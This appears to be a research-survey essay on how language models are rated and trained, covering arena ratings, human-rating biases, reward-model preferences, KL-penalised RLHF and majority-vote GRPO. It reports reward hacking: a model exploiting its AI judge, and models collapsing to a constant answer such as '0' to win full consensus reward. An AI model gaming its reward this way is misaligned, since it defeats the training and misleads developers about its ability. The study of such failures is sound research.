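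A developer can build a private version of such an arena. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one the company used while developing Beam, its first open-weight model. A language model calibrated to human preferences compared each candidate's answers to 455 prompts with those of six other models. Reflection fixed the rating of one outside model, GLM 5.2, at 1,000. Beam was rated about 1,044, which corresponds to an expected win rate of a little over 56 percent against GLM 5.2. Human raters preferred Beam to GLM 5.2 in 56.3 percent of comparisons.

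Earlier in development, changes to the examples on which Reflection first trained the model raised its rating by about 100 points, which took its predicted win rate against GLM 5.2 from 24 to 37 percent. The same gain would raise a win rate of 50 percent to 64, or one of 91 percent to 95. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the winning model makes.

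Giving each model a single number also assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension. Burden asks what it would mean for a chess program to beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. A Bradley-Terry rating cannot represent such a program and would average the two results. The assumption held up fairly well in Reflection's data. Raters scored answers on nine attributes, such as correctness, clarity and tone, and a single factor accounted for most of the pattern in these scores and correlated at 0.95 with the raters' overall preferences.

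### Beating the field on what voters notice

Voters notice an answer's length and layout more quickly than its errors, which may take an hour to find. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on Chatbot Arena, added each answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley-Terry model as predictors. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But a longer answer may also be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes some credit for real quality as well as for padding.

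Developers can also choose which model the voters see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results raises a rating even when the variants are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 identical variants will be rated about 20 points too high. The variants usually differ, so the developer also learns what voters like. Meta advertised the high rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later placed well below it, behind several models that were months older.

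Reflection met similar problems when it trained Beam on an AI judge's comparisons. The judge favoured long answers, so the company penalised length. It also penalised needless follow-up questions and passages where the model praised its own answer. In the first version of the training recipe, the arena rating peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its judge.

Grading a model against its competitors mostly rewards standing out, and what stands out changes as the field changes. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks. While its models were weak, raters' overall preferences depended most on coverage, meaning whether an answer dealt with every part of the request. As the models improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Once nearly every competitor writes long, thorough answers, adding another paragraph no longer wins votes, but writing a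 shorter answer may.

Votes can still work against unusual answers, because they record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 40 percent of voters find an odd, funny reply wonderful, while 60 percent slightly prefer a plain one. A model that always wrote the odd kind would be rated about 70 points below one that always wrote the plain kind. The plain reply wins because a majority likes it a little better, not because it is average, but the rating will favour familiar prose if voters happen to prefer it.

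How raters' disagreements are handled can add to this. Reflection had five people compare each pair of answers and used the mean of the three ratings that agreed most. If the five ratings are 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, that rule drops the two 5s and gives 2, while the mean of all five is 3.2. MLCommons likewise took a majority vote among three raters when it prepared training data for its labelling models. Both methods apply consensus scoring to judgments about answers, and either can be used before scoring by comparison or against a fixed standard.

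### Which people, and which models

A model's percentile against people depends on which people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced the figure to the February exam in Illinois. Many February test takers failed in July, and these repeat takers tend to score lower. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test takers.

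| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 in every row. That was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, regardless of how other test-takers scored. The last row is the most relevant to someone who wants legal help, because people who failed the bar exam can't practise law.

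Next year's law graduates will resemble this year's, but Burden argues that AI systems form no stable population, which makes it hard to borrow methods that psychologists developed for people. A developer can release ten slightly different versions of a model in a month, or withdraw one, and nobody has defined what a representative sample of models would be. For AILuminate's launch, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and let sponsors opt in. Three systems are missing from the French results because their providers refused or prohibited testing. None of the three is a small open model, but if the maker of a very safe small open model withheld it, every other chatbot's grade could improve.

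Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a population of models a "very volatile" reference point. They propose fixed scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as quantitative reasoning. A language model reads a test question and uses a written rubric to judge how much of each ability it demands, without seeing how any AI system answered. Human results then give the levels a common unit. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

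L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. The researchers estimate B separately for each kind of ability so that a level means the same thing across all of them.

The choice of norm group has a large effect here too. A question that 70 percent of graduates can answer has a difficulty of 0.15 if graduates are the norm group. If the norm group is the world's population and only 4 percent can answer it, its difficulty is 1.4. No one has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing tests, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a description of the people who took each test and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and forgetting.

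They checked the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best version had low errors and mostly preserved the order of difficulty. This is encouraging for groups that took the tests, but it is weaker evidence about people who never take them. The proposal still has an advantage over a ranking of models, because a new model doesn't change how many people can solve a given problem, even if it outperforms all earlier ones. And because the rubric describes what each level demands, a result of "level 3" still has meaning even if the estimate of how many people worldwide could reach it turns out to be wrong.

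### Choosing questions and moving references

Benchmark designers can also use a panel of models to choose which questions to keep. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) starts from the problem that strong models often get nearly the same score. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3 and 90.4 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but were more than 20 points apart on a harder successor. The researchers tried each candidate question 40 times on each of nine models and kept it only if at least one model passed between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

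They then estimated every question's difficulty and every model's ability together, using the Rasch model from educational testing. It has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with a model playing against a question instead of another model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Again, only the difference counts, so someone has to choose a zero point. Wang and colleagues set it at the average ability of the nine models. They keep the questions' difficulties fixed when they test a new model. If the model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, a search program writes new ones near its level. The nine original models also answer the new questions, which places those questions on the old scale.

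The filter makes sense for locating a model on that scale, because a question that everyone passes helps very little with that, as in the school tests that Popham criticised. But some of the questions test whether a model refuses harmful requests. If all nine models always refuse to help with a particular crime, the filter removes the request, and the remaining questions might not show that a later model has started to help. The filter also removes a question that eight models always pass and the ninth always fails, although that result would matter to someone about to deploy the ninth model.

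Reflection's report contains a moving reference of another kind. To combine benchmarks with different units, the company rescaled each result between two reference models:

rescaled score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The lower reference is a model that Reflection wanted at least to match, and the upper one is a stronger model that it was aiming for at the time. The company replaced the upper reference with stronger models as development went on. A score of 70 becomes 0.5 when the references score 60 and 80, but 0.25 if the new upper reference scores 100.

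A new reference can change which of two candidates ranks higher. Suppose model P scores 70 on coding and 50 on dialogue, while model Q scores 66 and 56. The references score 60 and 80 on coding and 40 and 80 on dialogue.

| Upper reference for coding | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

P leads under the first reference and Q under the second, although neither model's answers have changed. The higher reference halves the value of each point in coding. This can't happen with AILuminate's overall grade, because MLCommons divides every system's violation rate by the same number, which doesn't change their order. Reflection warns that combined scores are comparable only under the same set of references, and it kept the references fixed within each comparison. It also used the combined score as a target for improving the model, so changing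 the references could change which improvements looked most worthwhile.

A benchmark's designers can avoid the problem by freezing the references. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build their own feedback, includes one set of chess-style ratings and converts them using the minimum and range of a fixed panel of models. A rating of 1,100, for example, always becomes the same number, even after much stronger models arrive. This makes the scale better than a moving one for measuring progress over two years, though worse for setting next month's target.

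### Where comparison works well

Comparison is most useful when nobody can write down the standard, as with a letter of condolence, or when people can recognise the better of two answers but can't agree on a mark for either. AI judges also seem to be better at comparing answers than at marking them. When Reflection had its judge mark each answer separately, the marks for answers to the same prompt spanned only about a quarter of the range. Comparing each answer with a fixed answer from another model separated the answers better and gave a more useful training signal.

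## Human ratings that favour familiar text

Votes and the ratings used to train reward models favour ordinary prose only if the people giving them prefer it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do, and uses the term typicality bias for people's tendency to rate the more predictable of two equally good answers higher. The idea comes from findings in psychology that people come to like what they see often and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues think the bias is a major cause of mode collapse, in which an assistant keeps giving the same few answers when many others would do. Other researchers had mostly blamed poor reward models or the training method, but if raters prefer familiar text, a reward model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will score it higher too.

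### The test on HelpSteer

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used *HelpSteer*, a data set from the chip company Nvidia (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States rated a language model's answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Written guidelines defined every level of each scale.

Zhang and colleagues picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how predictable each answer was to a base model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability before it sees it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the answer's log-likelihood per token, written ℓ below. The more predictable the answer, the higher the average. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the ratings:

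P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

If predictability made no difference, α would be zero. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. When two answers differed in predictability by one standard deviation, the more predictable one had about a 59 percent chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to all 28,283 usable pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, and α fell only to 0.46 and 0.49.

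The annotators rated each answer independently against a written standard, and Zhang and colleagues later converted the ratings into comparisons. If the bias is real, it affected criterion-referenced ratings, so replacing comparisons with a fixed standard would not be enough to remove it.

### Equal correctness and equal quality

The test treats two answers with the same correctness rating as equally good. In HelpSteer, a correct answer includes all the relevant facts and makes no errors. It can still ramble or jump about, and such text may be hard for a base model to predict. Wang, Dong and colleagues used predictability under a base model as their automatic measure of coherence, because a base model can almost always distinguish a text from a shuffled copy. Predictability, which the test uses to measure typicality, is therefore a measure of quality in HelpSteer.

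HelpSteer's own figures allow a rough check of whether coherence explains the effect. Correctness ratings correlated with helpfulness at 0.85 and account for 72.7 percent of its variance by themselves. Coherence ratings correlated with helpfulness at 0.63, but adding coherence, complexity and verbosity to correctness raises the variance explained only to 73.0 percent. Coherence therefore adds almost nothing once correctness is known, and is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

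The correctness ratings are a bigger worry because a five-level scale is coarse, and two answers that both get a 3 may well differ in correctness. The odds ratios that Zhang and colleagues report imply that gaps in predictability were about twice as large across all pairs as among pairs rated equally correct. Answers that differ in correctness therefore seem to differ more in predictability, and some of that link probably remains among the pairs with equal ratings.

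Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate quality from predictability. They wanted pairs of short stories by the same model that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, easily made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river, in the next line the river has been gone for centuries, and a character then wonders why it is missing from the map. They also tried picking the most and least predictable of the model's ordinary stories.

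The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. Marking down an incoherent story, such as the one about the river, does not show a bias toward familiar text. Eight pairs from one small model can't show how much of the HelpSteer effect comes from such cases, but they make it likely that 0.57 is too high an estimate of bias alone.

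Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 comparisons from each of four other preference data sets and measured predictability with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 54 to 62 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Most of these data sets lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so this time the researchers did not hold correctness equal, and the result could mean either that raters favour familiar text or that better answers are easier to predict. Larger base models gave higher percentages, which fits both explanations, because a larger model is better at predicting facts as well as stock phrases. In one of the four data sets, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

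Raters had less room to favour predictable text in HelpSteer's successor, another of the four. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, which leaves 11 percent of the variance in helpfulness unexplained by correctness, compared with 27 percent in the original. A modest preference for predictable text still seems the most natural explanation of all these results, though its size is uncertain.

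### What training does with a small bias

A modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. The reason is that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward / β). The proof starts from what training maximises for a single prompt:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability for answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and r(y) is the reward. Call the policy with that form π*:

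π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the first expression gives

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the best policy.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is an answer's true quality plus α × log π_ref(y), with the base model as the reference. Then exp(r(y) / β) contains the factor π_ref(y)^(α/β), and the best policy becomes

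π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so among them training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive bias makes this power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, so the odds become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1, and the probabilities become about 94 and 6 percent. With β at 1, the power is 1.57 and the probabilities become only about 65 and 35 percent.

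These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the weight to the average log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. The power then drops from 6.7 to 1.057, which changes the 60/40 split only to about 61/39.

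The bias can still have a large effect at that weight, because a long answer has many near-copies in the same style and they all gain reward together. Suppose half of the base model's answers are in a plain style and half in an unusual one, with equal quality, and the unusual ones are one standard deviation less predictable per token. By the HelpSteer fit, the plain style earns about 0.35 more reward. Its share rises from 50 to 59 percent when the penalty coefficient β is 1, and to 97 percent when β is 0.1. The strong narrowing therefore still occurs after the correction if the penalty is light and training gets close to the best policy.

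### Collapse with a perfect reward

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) find a similar collapse without any bias in the raters. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model that has learned from people's choices.) They assume a reward model that reproduces human preferences exactly and ask whether the trained policy does too.

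If 70 percent of people prefer tea to coffee as a suggested drink, the Bradley-Terry model puts the difference in reward at log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Let the reference model suggest each equally often. After training, the odds are

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the policy suggests tea 70 percent of the time, which matches the preferences. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so it suggests tea more than 99.9 percent of the time. Without any penalty, the policy would suggest tea every time even if the preference were only 51 to 49, because always giving the answer with the highest reward earns the most on average. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a policy almost completely ignores what the minority prefers.

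*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer that the reference model allows keeps some probability. The two results are compatible, but an answer can keep some probability and still rarely appear. At odds of 4,800 to 1 against coffee, a person who asks for a hundred drinks has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

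The table compares the two accounts for a prompt with two possible answers. The familiarity bias applies to whole answers here, as in the joke example.

| Reference model's split | Difference in reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | none | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 60 / 40 | familiarity bias of 0.57 | 65 / 35 | 94 / 6 |
| 50 / 50 | 70 percent of people prefer the first | 70 / 30 | over 99.9 / under 0.1 |
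| 60 / 40 | 70 percent of people prefer the second | 39 / 61 | under 0.1 / over 99.9 |

The accounts are compatible, because a light penalty magnifies every difference in reward, including one caused by a familiarity bias. The policy loses variety in both accounts, but it moves toward typical text only in Zhang and colleagues' account, where it settles on the answer that the base model already gave most often. In Xiao and colleagues' account, it settles on the answer that most raters prefer, which can be the rarer one, as in the last row.

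A heavy penalty also has a drawback, because the reference model's probabilities can outweigh the raters' preferences. With β at 1, the trained policy's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's. If the reference model suggests tea only 10 percent of the time, a 70 percent preference for tea raises that to 21 percent, so the policy mostly suggests the drink that fewer people want. Lopsided reference models are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token.

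Their remedy is to drop the reference model and reward the policy for entropy instead, which in theory makes its probabilities match the raters' preferences. In practice, a small model trained this way became much worse at producing coherent language. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. So they brought back the reference model to discourage answers to which it assigns very low probability. On Llama-2-7B, with β at 1, this version cut the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The policy's entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so following people's preferences more closely doesn't necessarily give more varied answers.

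### What reward models score highly

Real reward models are far from perfect copies of their raters' judgments. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with more of a single feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon. In one example, it changed a remark that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they compared four reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority choice of three people.

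The reward models disagreed with people about jargon and vagueness more than half the time, usually by choosing the response with the jargon or the vague claims. They also overvalued length. They strongly preferred lists, but people chose lists about as often, so the models did not overvalue structure by their raters' standard. Across all five features, the amount of a feature had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clearer positive correlation with reward model choices (0.36).

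The reward models seem to have amplified a slight preference in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5 percent.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small amount of biased data can make a reward model favour particular formatting. Their initial reward model chose an answer with a list over the same answer without one 51 percent of the time. After they added pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7 percent of the data, it chose the list 77.5 percent of the time. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. Policies trained on such reward models used more lists and bold type than before, presumably because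 adding a list is easier than improving the content.

In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' results, written criteria seem to have reduced some format preferences but not others. GPT-4 showed weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, a data set for which it had scored qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following separately. The researchers suggest that the separate scores kept its ratings focused on content. A reward model that scored several attributes was also nearly neutral about lists and emojis, choosing them 50.5 and 55 percent of the time, but it chose bold type 98 percent of the time.

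Reward models no longer favour longer answers in general, because developers have corrected this well-known bias, sometimes too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem alongside a right one, which was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones penalised it and chose the wrong answer more often when the right one was padded.

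Fein and colleagues also looked for preferences for the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more predictable each was to one language model than to nine others. This relative familiarity was correlated with the reward for all five reward models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A policy trained on such a reward may drift toward one model's style or away from another's. Because the measure subtracts how predictable the answer is to the other models, it can't show a preference for ordinary language.

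Nik Khah and Bahreini tested that more directly, with language models as judges. They followed two families of small models from the base model through training on examples and on preference pairs, and had every version judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. If preference training passes on a preference for familiar text, the later versions should choose the more predictable story more often. When the judges were asked which story was better, the estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point in every trained version, though the data do not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs with the widest gaps in predictability. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges gave more weight to length. These were small judges rather than dedicated reward models, but the result is evidence against the idea that raters pass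 on a strong preference for predictable text to every model trained on their choices.

### Are the favoured features typical of human text?

A preference for jargon or bold type pulls a model toward the corpus only if the corpus is full of both. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses "slop" to mean phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in models' output than in human text, including formulaic constructions, sensory clichés, intensifiers and character names. By this definition, a model that produces more slop has moved away from human writing, however stale its output sounds.

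Human raters can cause such a move. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied words that assistants overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". In an experiment that imitated the collection of human feedback, participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words.

Under the formula for the best policy, a mild preference can turn into overuse. Suppose the reference model uses a word in 1 percent of its answers, and raters prefer the version with the word 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to about half a point of extra reward. With β at 0.1, the odds of using the word rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the word appears in 60 percent of the trained model's answers. No rater chose that frequency, since each saw one pair at a time and liked the word slightly, perhaps because it was still fresh.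 This is the reverse of typicality bias, because the raters favoured a word the reference model seldom used.

Some slop comes from tuning data rather than ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune it.

Training can make text more predictable overall even while it multiplies a few odd words. Nik Khah and Bahreini used an unrelated base model to score their models' stories, and those by the trained versions were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token in one model family and about 25 percent less in the other. Favourite words such as "delve" make up a small share of a story, so a story can contain far too many of them and still be easy to predict on average. Low average surprise also doesn't make a story typical of human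 writing. Similarly, a hundred heads in a row is the most likely single sequence from a coin that favours heads, but it isn't a typical one. A base model's predictions may not reflect human writing alone, either. If its training data include recent web pages, it has probably learned from a good deal of chatbot prose, and an annotator who prefers text that the model predicts well may partly be preferring the way assistants already write.

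## Reinforcement learning with an answer key and with a majority vote

With human ratings, it is hard to tell whether a drift toward familiar text comes from the raters' taste or from the way their ratings become rewards. Mathematics problems mostly avoid this difficulty. A program can compare a model's final answer with an answer key, which gives a criterion score. If there is no key, it can compare the answer with the one the model gives most often, which gives a consensus score. The same training algorithm works with both rewards, so researchers can change the definition of a good answer without changing the rest of the training setup.

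### Scoring an answer against its group

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to *OR Else* (2026), it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used it on a larger scale to train its reasoning model R1. For each problem, the training program takes these steps:

1. It samples a group of answers from the current policy, often 8 or 16.
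2. It gives each answer a reward, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's group-relative advantage.
5. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update can go.

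Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Six answers agree on 12, which is wrong, and two give the correct result, 15.

| Answers | Reward from the key | Advantage | Reward from the vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six answers of 12 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Two answers of 15 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

With the answer key, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or 1.73. With the majority vote, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is the same, and every score changes sign. A correct answer now gets −1.73, so the algorithm discourages it exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged it with the key.

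### Grading on a curve

GRPO's advantages are norm-referenced even when the rewards come from an answer key. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely a matter of an answer's value relative to its peers on the same prompt. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct answer's advantage is

√((1 − p) / p)

A correct answer gets 2.65 if it is the only correct one among eight, but 0.38 if seven are correct. This is grading on a curve, with the model's own current answers as the norm group.

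Grading on a curve makes an answer with an above-average reward more probable, whether its wording and method are ordinary or bizarre. It doesn't itself pull answers toward the average, because the group's mean is a mean of rewards. Subtracting that mean also leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. If every answer to a problem earned the same reward, the updates would cancel out on average, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. Because the mean includes each answer's own reward, subtracting it does shrink the expected update, by an eighth in a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail.

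When all eight answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Similarly, a question that every pupil answers correctly doesn't help rank the pupils. With an answer key, the advantages are all zero when the eight answers are all right or all wrong, whereas with a majority vote they are all zero when the eight answers are the same, even if that answer is wrong.

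### Gains without an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without showing them the correct answers. For each question, the model produced 64 answers, and the most common one became the label. Answers that matched the label earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the 64 answers.

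Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of easier problems. Its score on the science questions of GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, started at only 0.8 percent on the AIME and ended at zero.

Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could outperform the starting model's majority vote, which supplied their first labels, and come close to models trained on the true answers. The labels can improve because the model votes again at every update, and what it learns on one problem may correct its majority answer on another.

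The main weakness of a majority vote is that the majority may be wrong from the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error: a small sample may miss the answer that the model favours overall, or the favoured answer may itself be wrong. More votes make the majority more likely to match the favoured answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over 9 samples is then right 73 percent of the time, and one over 101 samples about 98 percent. If the model chooses the right answer only 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to 27 and 2 percent.

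Their own method makes updates more cautious when the votes are split, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't distinguish a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Its method gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an outside tool, which restores a standard independent of the model's own answers.

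### Collapse into one answer

Majority-vote training can also fail by rewarding a model for giving the same answer regardless of the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a small model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. Every answer sampled for each question was 0, so all of them earned full reward.

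*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had described a more extreme version, in which the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a fixed answer that hardly depended on the question. A model that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect consensus score. Further training can't move it off that answer, because when every response in a group agrees, all the advantages are zero.

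*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how one answer can spread across unrelated problems. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes "0" more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. "0" then gets more votes on those problems, which leads to more updates that reinforce it. Changing the final answer also adds little to the KL penalty, because it changes a few tokens and leaves hundreds of tokens of reasoning as they were. In the paper's experiments, the answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning did.

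This account fits the finding in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) that collapse is more likely with larger training sets and with base models whose answers vary more. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small data sets prevent collapse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Small data sets may also help explain the good results of Zuo and colleagues, who trained on one benchmark at a time. Their AIME benchmark, which combines the two exams held in 2024, has only 30 problems. It is less clear how much a starting model's confidence protects it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* found that confident models never collapsed, even with much longer training, while Ye and colleagues found that a stronger 14-billion-parameter model avoided early collapse but still got worse late in training.

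### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues' remedy keeps the vote but stops it from acting directly on the final answer. During each update, they mask the final answer's tokens, so the advantage changes only the probability of the reasoning before them. The model can no longer raise its reward simply by learning to write "0" at the end.

They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with the share of the group that gave the same answer, as in the proportion scoring of the older emotional intelligence tests. They get more votes with little extra compute by showing the model two of its solutions at a time and asking for a short final answer.

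The mask seems to matter most for stability. When Ye and colleagues removed it, training collapsed again. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, got gradually worse at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 problems with known answers, which only the answer-key version could use. The model averaged 43.9 percent across nine benchmarks with the key, 43.3 percent with masking and 41.4 percent with an ordinary majority vote. The majority-vote score comes from the best point before collapse, and finding that point required correct answers to a validation set.

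Masking doesn't correct a wrong majority. In the example with six answers of 12 and two of 15, proportion scoring gives rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. The update still discourages the reasoning that led to the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues also tried masking in the setting of Zuo and colleagues, where the model trains on the test questions. They reported average accuracy (pass@1) and pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k set to 4, 8 or 16 depending on the benchmark. The table averages each measure over the five benchmarks.

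| Model | pass@1 before | Vote | Masked | pass@k before | Vote | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

Ye and colleagues combine average accuracy and pass@k, and conclude that voting made the Llama model worse because it converged on wrong answers. But the model's average accuracy rose by almost six points, while its pass@k fell by more than nine. In all three models, voting improved the typical attempt but worsened the best of several. Masking recovered much of the lost pass@k, though two of the models still ended with a lower pass@k than they started with.

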